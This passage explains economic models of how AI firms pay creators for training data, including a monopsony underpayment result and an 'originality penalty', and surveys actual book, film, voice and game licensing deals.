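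The result depends heavily on each creator being hard to replace. With two creators, losing one removes much of the AI's advantage. A platform with a million contributors loses little when almost any one of them leaves, so it has little reason to protect their sales even when it doesn't pay them. In that case, payment would raise their income without causing much extra displacement. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform has less reason to protect sales if it can keep using the pictures of people who leave. The mechanism also requires the platform to set the price of human work, but authors on Amazon and developers on Steam set their own prices. If prompting takes enough effort, the weaker creator sells pictures again even when the platform pays creators.

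### How a powerful buyer underpays

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the effort people put into new work. In its model, a single AI firm buys content from many creators to estimate the best response to a user's request. Each creator's work differs from that best response because of the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort, and a shared convention or bias, which affects unoriginal creators more.

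The firm offers the creator a price p per unit of effort. Supplying effort h costs the creator ch²/2 in total, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and the creator supplies h = p/c. If the firm can take the work for free, p is zero and the creator supplies no effort.

With full property rights, the firm has to pay but can choose the price. Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds $1 to the value of the AI. To get effort h, the firm must offer a price of ch for every unit, so its profit is

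h − ch²

The firm's profit is highest when the creator's effort, h, is 1/(2c). The combined gain to the firm and creator, h − ch²/2, is highest when h = 1/c. The firm therefore pays 50 cents for a unit worth $1 and gets half the effort that would maximise the combined gain. To get more, it would have to raise the price it pays for every unit.

Unoriginal creators' effort falls less far below the ideal level than original creators' effort does. When many unoriginal creators follow the same convention, the value of extra effort falls roughly in proportion to 1/h², where h is effort, because other works already contain most of what it adds. Setting this against the firm's higher cost of buying more halves h³, so effort falls only to 1/∛2, or about 79%, of the ideal level. Dai and colleagues call the difference between the two groups an "originality penalty". The price of original work falls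 further short of the ideal, though it isn't necessarily lower than the price of unoriginal work.

The shortfall can worsen over time. As models improve, unoriginal creators rely on them more and their works become more alike, which makes extra data less valuable. If the AI firm pays every creator the same price, that price may become too low to keep original creators in the market. Without them the AI stops improving, however much unoriginal work the firm buys. This result depends on the single price, because a firm that could recognise original work would pay more for it.

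Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to their contribution. They show that this restores the ideal effort if the intermediary knows everything relevant about the creators, which no real organisation would.

Some of the other assumptions fit entertainment badly. Novelists earn money from readers, so free training on their books wouldn't reduce their effort to zero unless AI books took all their sales. Several AI companies buy data, which should push prices above what a single buyer would pay. Novelists aren't looking for one best answer, so a model of accuracy is little use for deciding how original fiction should be.

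### What actual licences pay for

The best-known book licence pays a flat fee. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered $5,000 per title for three years of AI training on some older non-fiction books, split equally between author and publisher. Microsoft was reportedly the buyer. The author's $2,500 is a modest supplement to royalties, about 9% of the $27,000 that six months' work costs at average pay. Because the fee was the same for every title, it gave no extra reward for originality, as in the model by Dai and colleagues. It also didn't grow with AI revenue, unlike the payments in the model by Luo and colleagues. Those payments resemble Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, which shares licensing revenue with the people whose pictures it uses.

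Licensing books for AI training is difficult because individual authors usually hold the rights. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences but found that publishers often couldn't sell the training rights and that no organisation licensed them collectively. An intermediary that licensed these rights collectively could help, even if it couldn't measure originality.

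Film studios own their catalogues, so they can sign AI licensing deals more easily, but the benefits go to them first. In September 2024 Lionsgate let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its films and series, and planned to use the model in its own productions. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms. A studio like this gains mainly from cheaper production, and the people who made the films get a share only if their contracts provide for one.

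For games, the best-known licences cover voices. In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA agreed terms with Replica Studios that let performers license digital copies of their voices to game developers. Training a model to generate a game requires recordings of play, which a large company may already have. Microsoft trained its Muse model on about seven years' worth of play from *Bleeding Edge*, a game from one of its own studios. Players had agreed to the recording when they accepted the game's terms. This resembles the unpaid version of Luo and colleagues' platform, except that Microsoft had so many players that it could do without any one of them.
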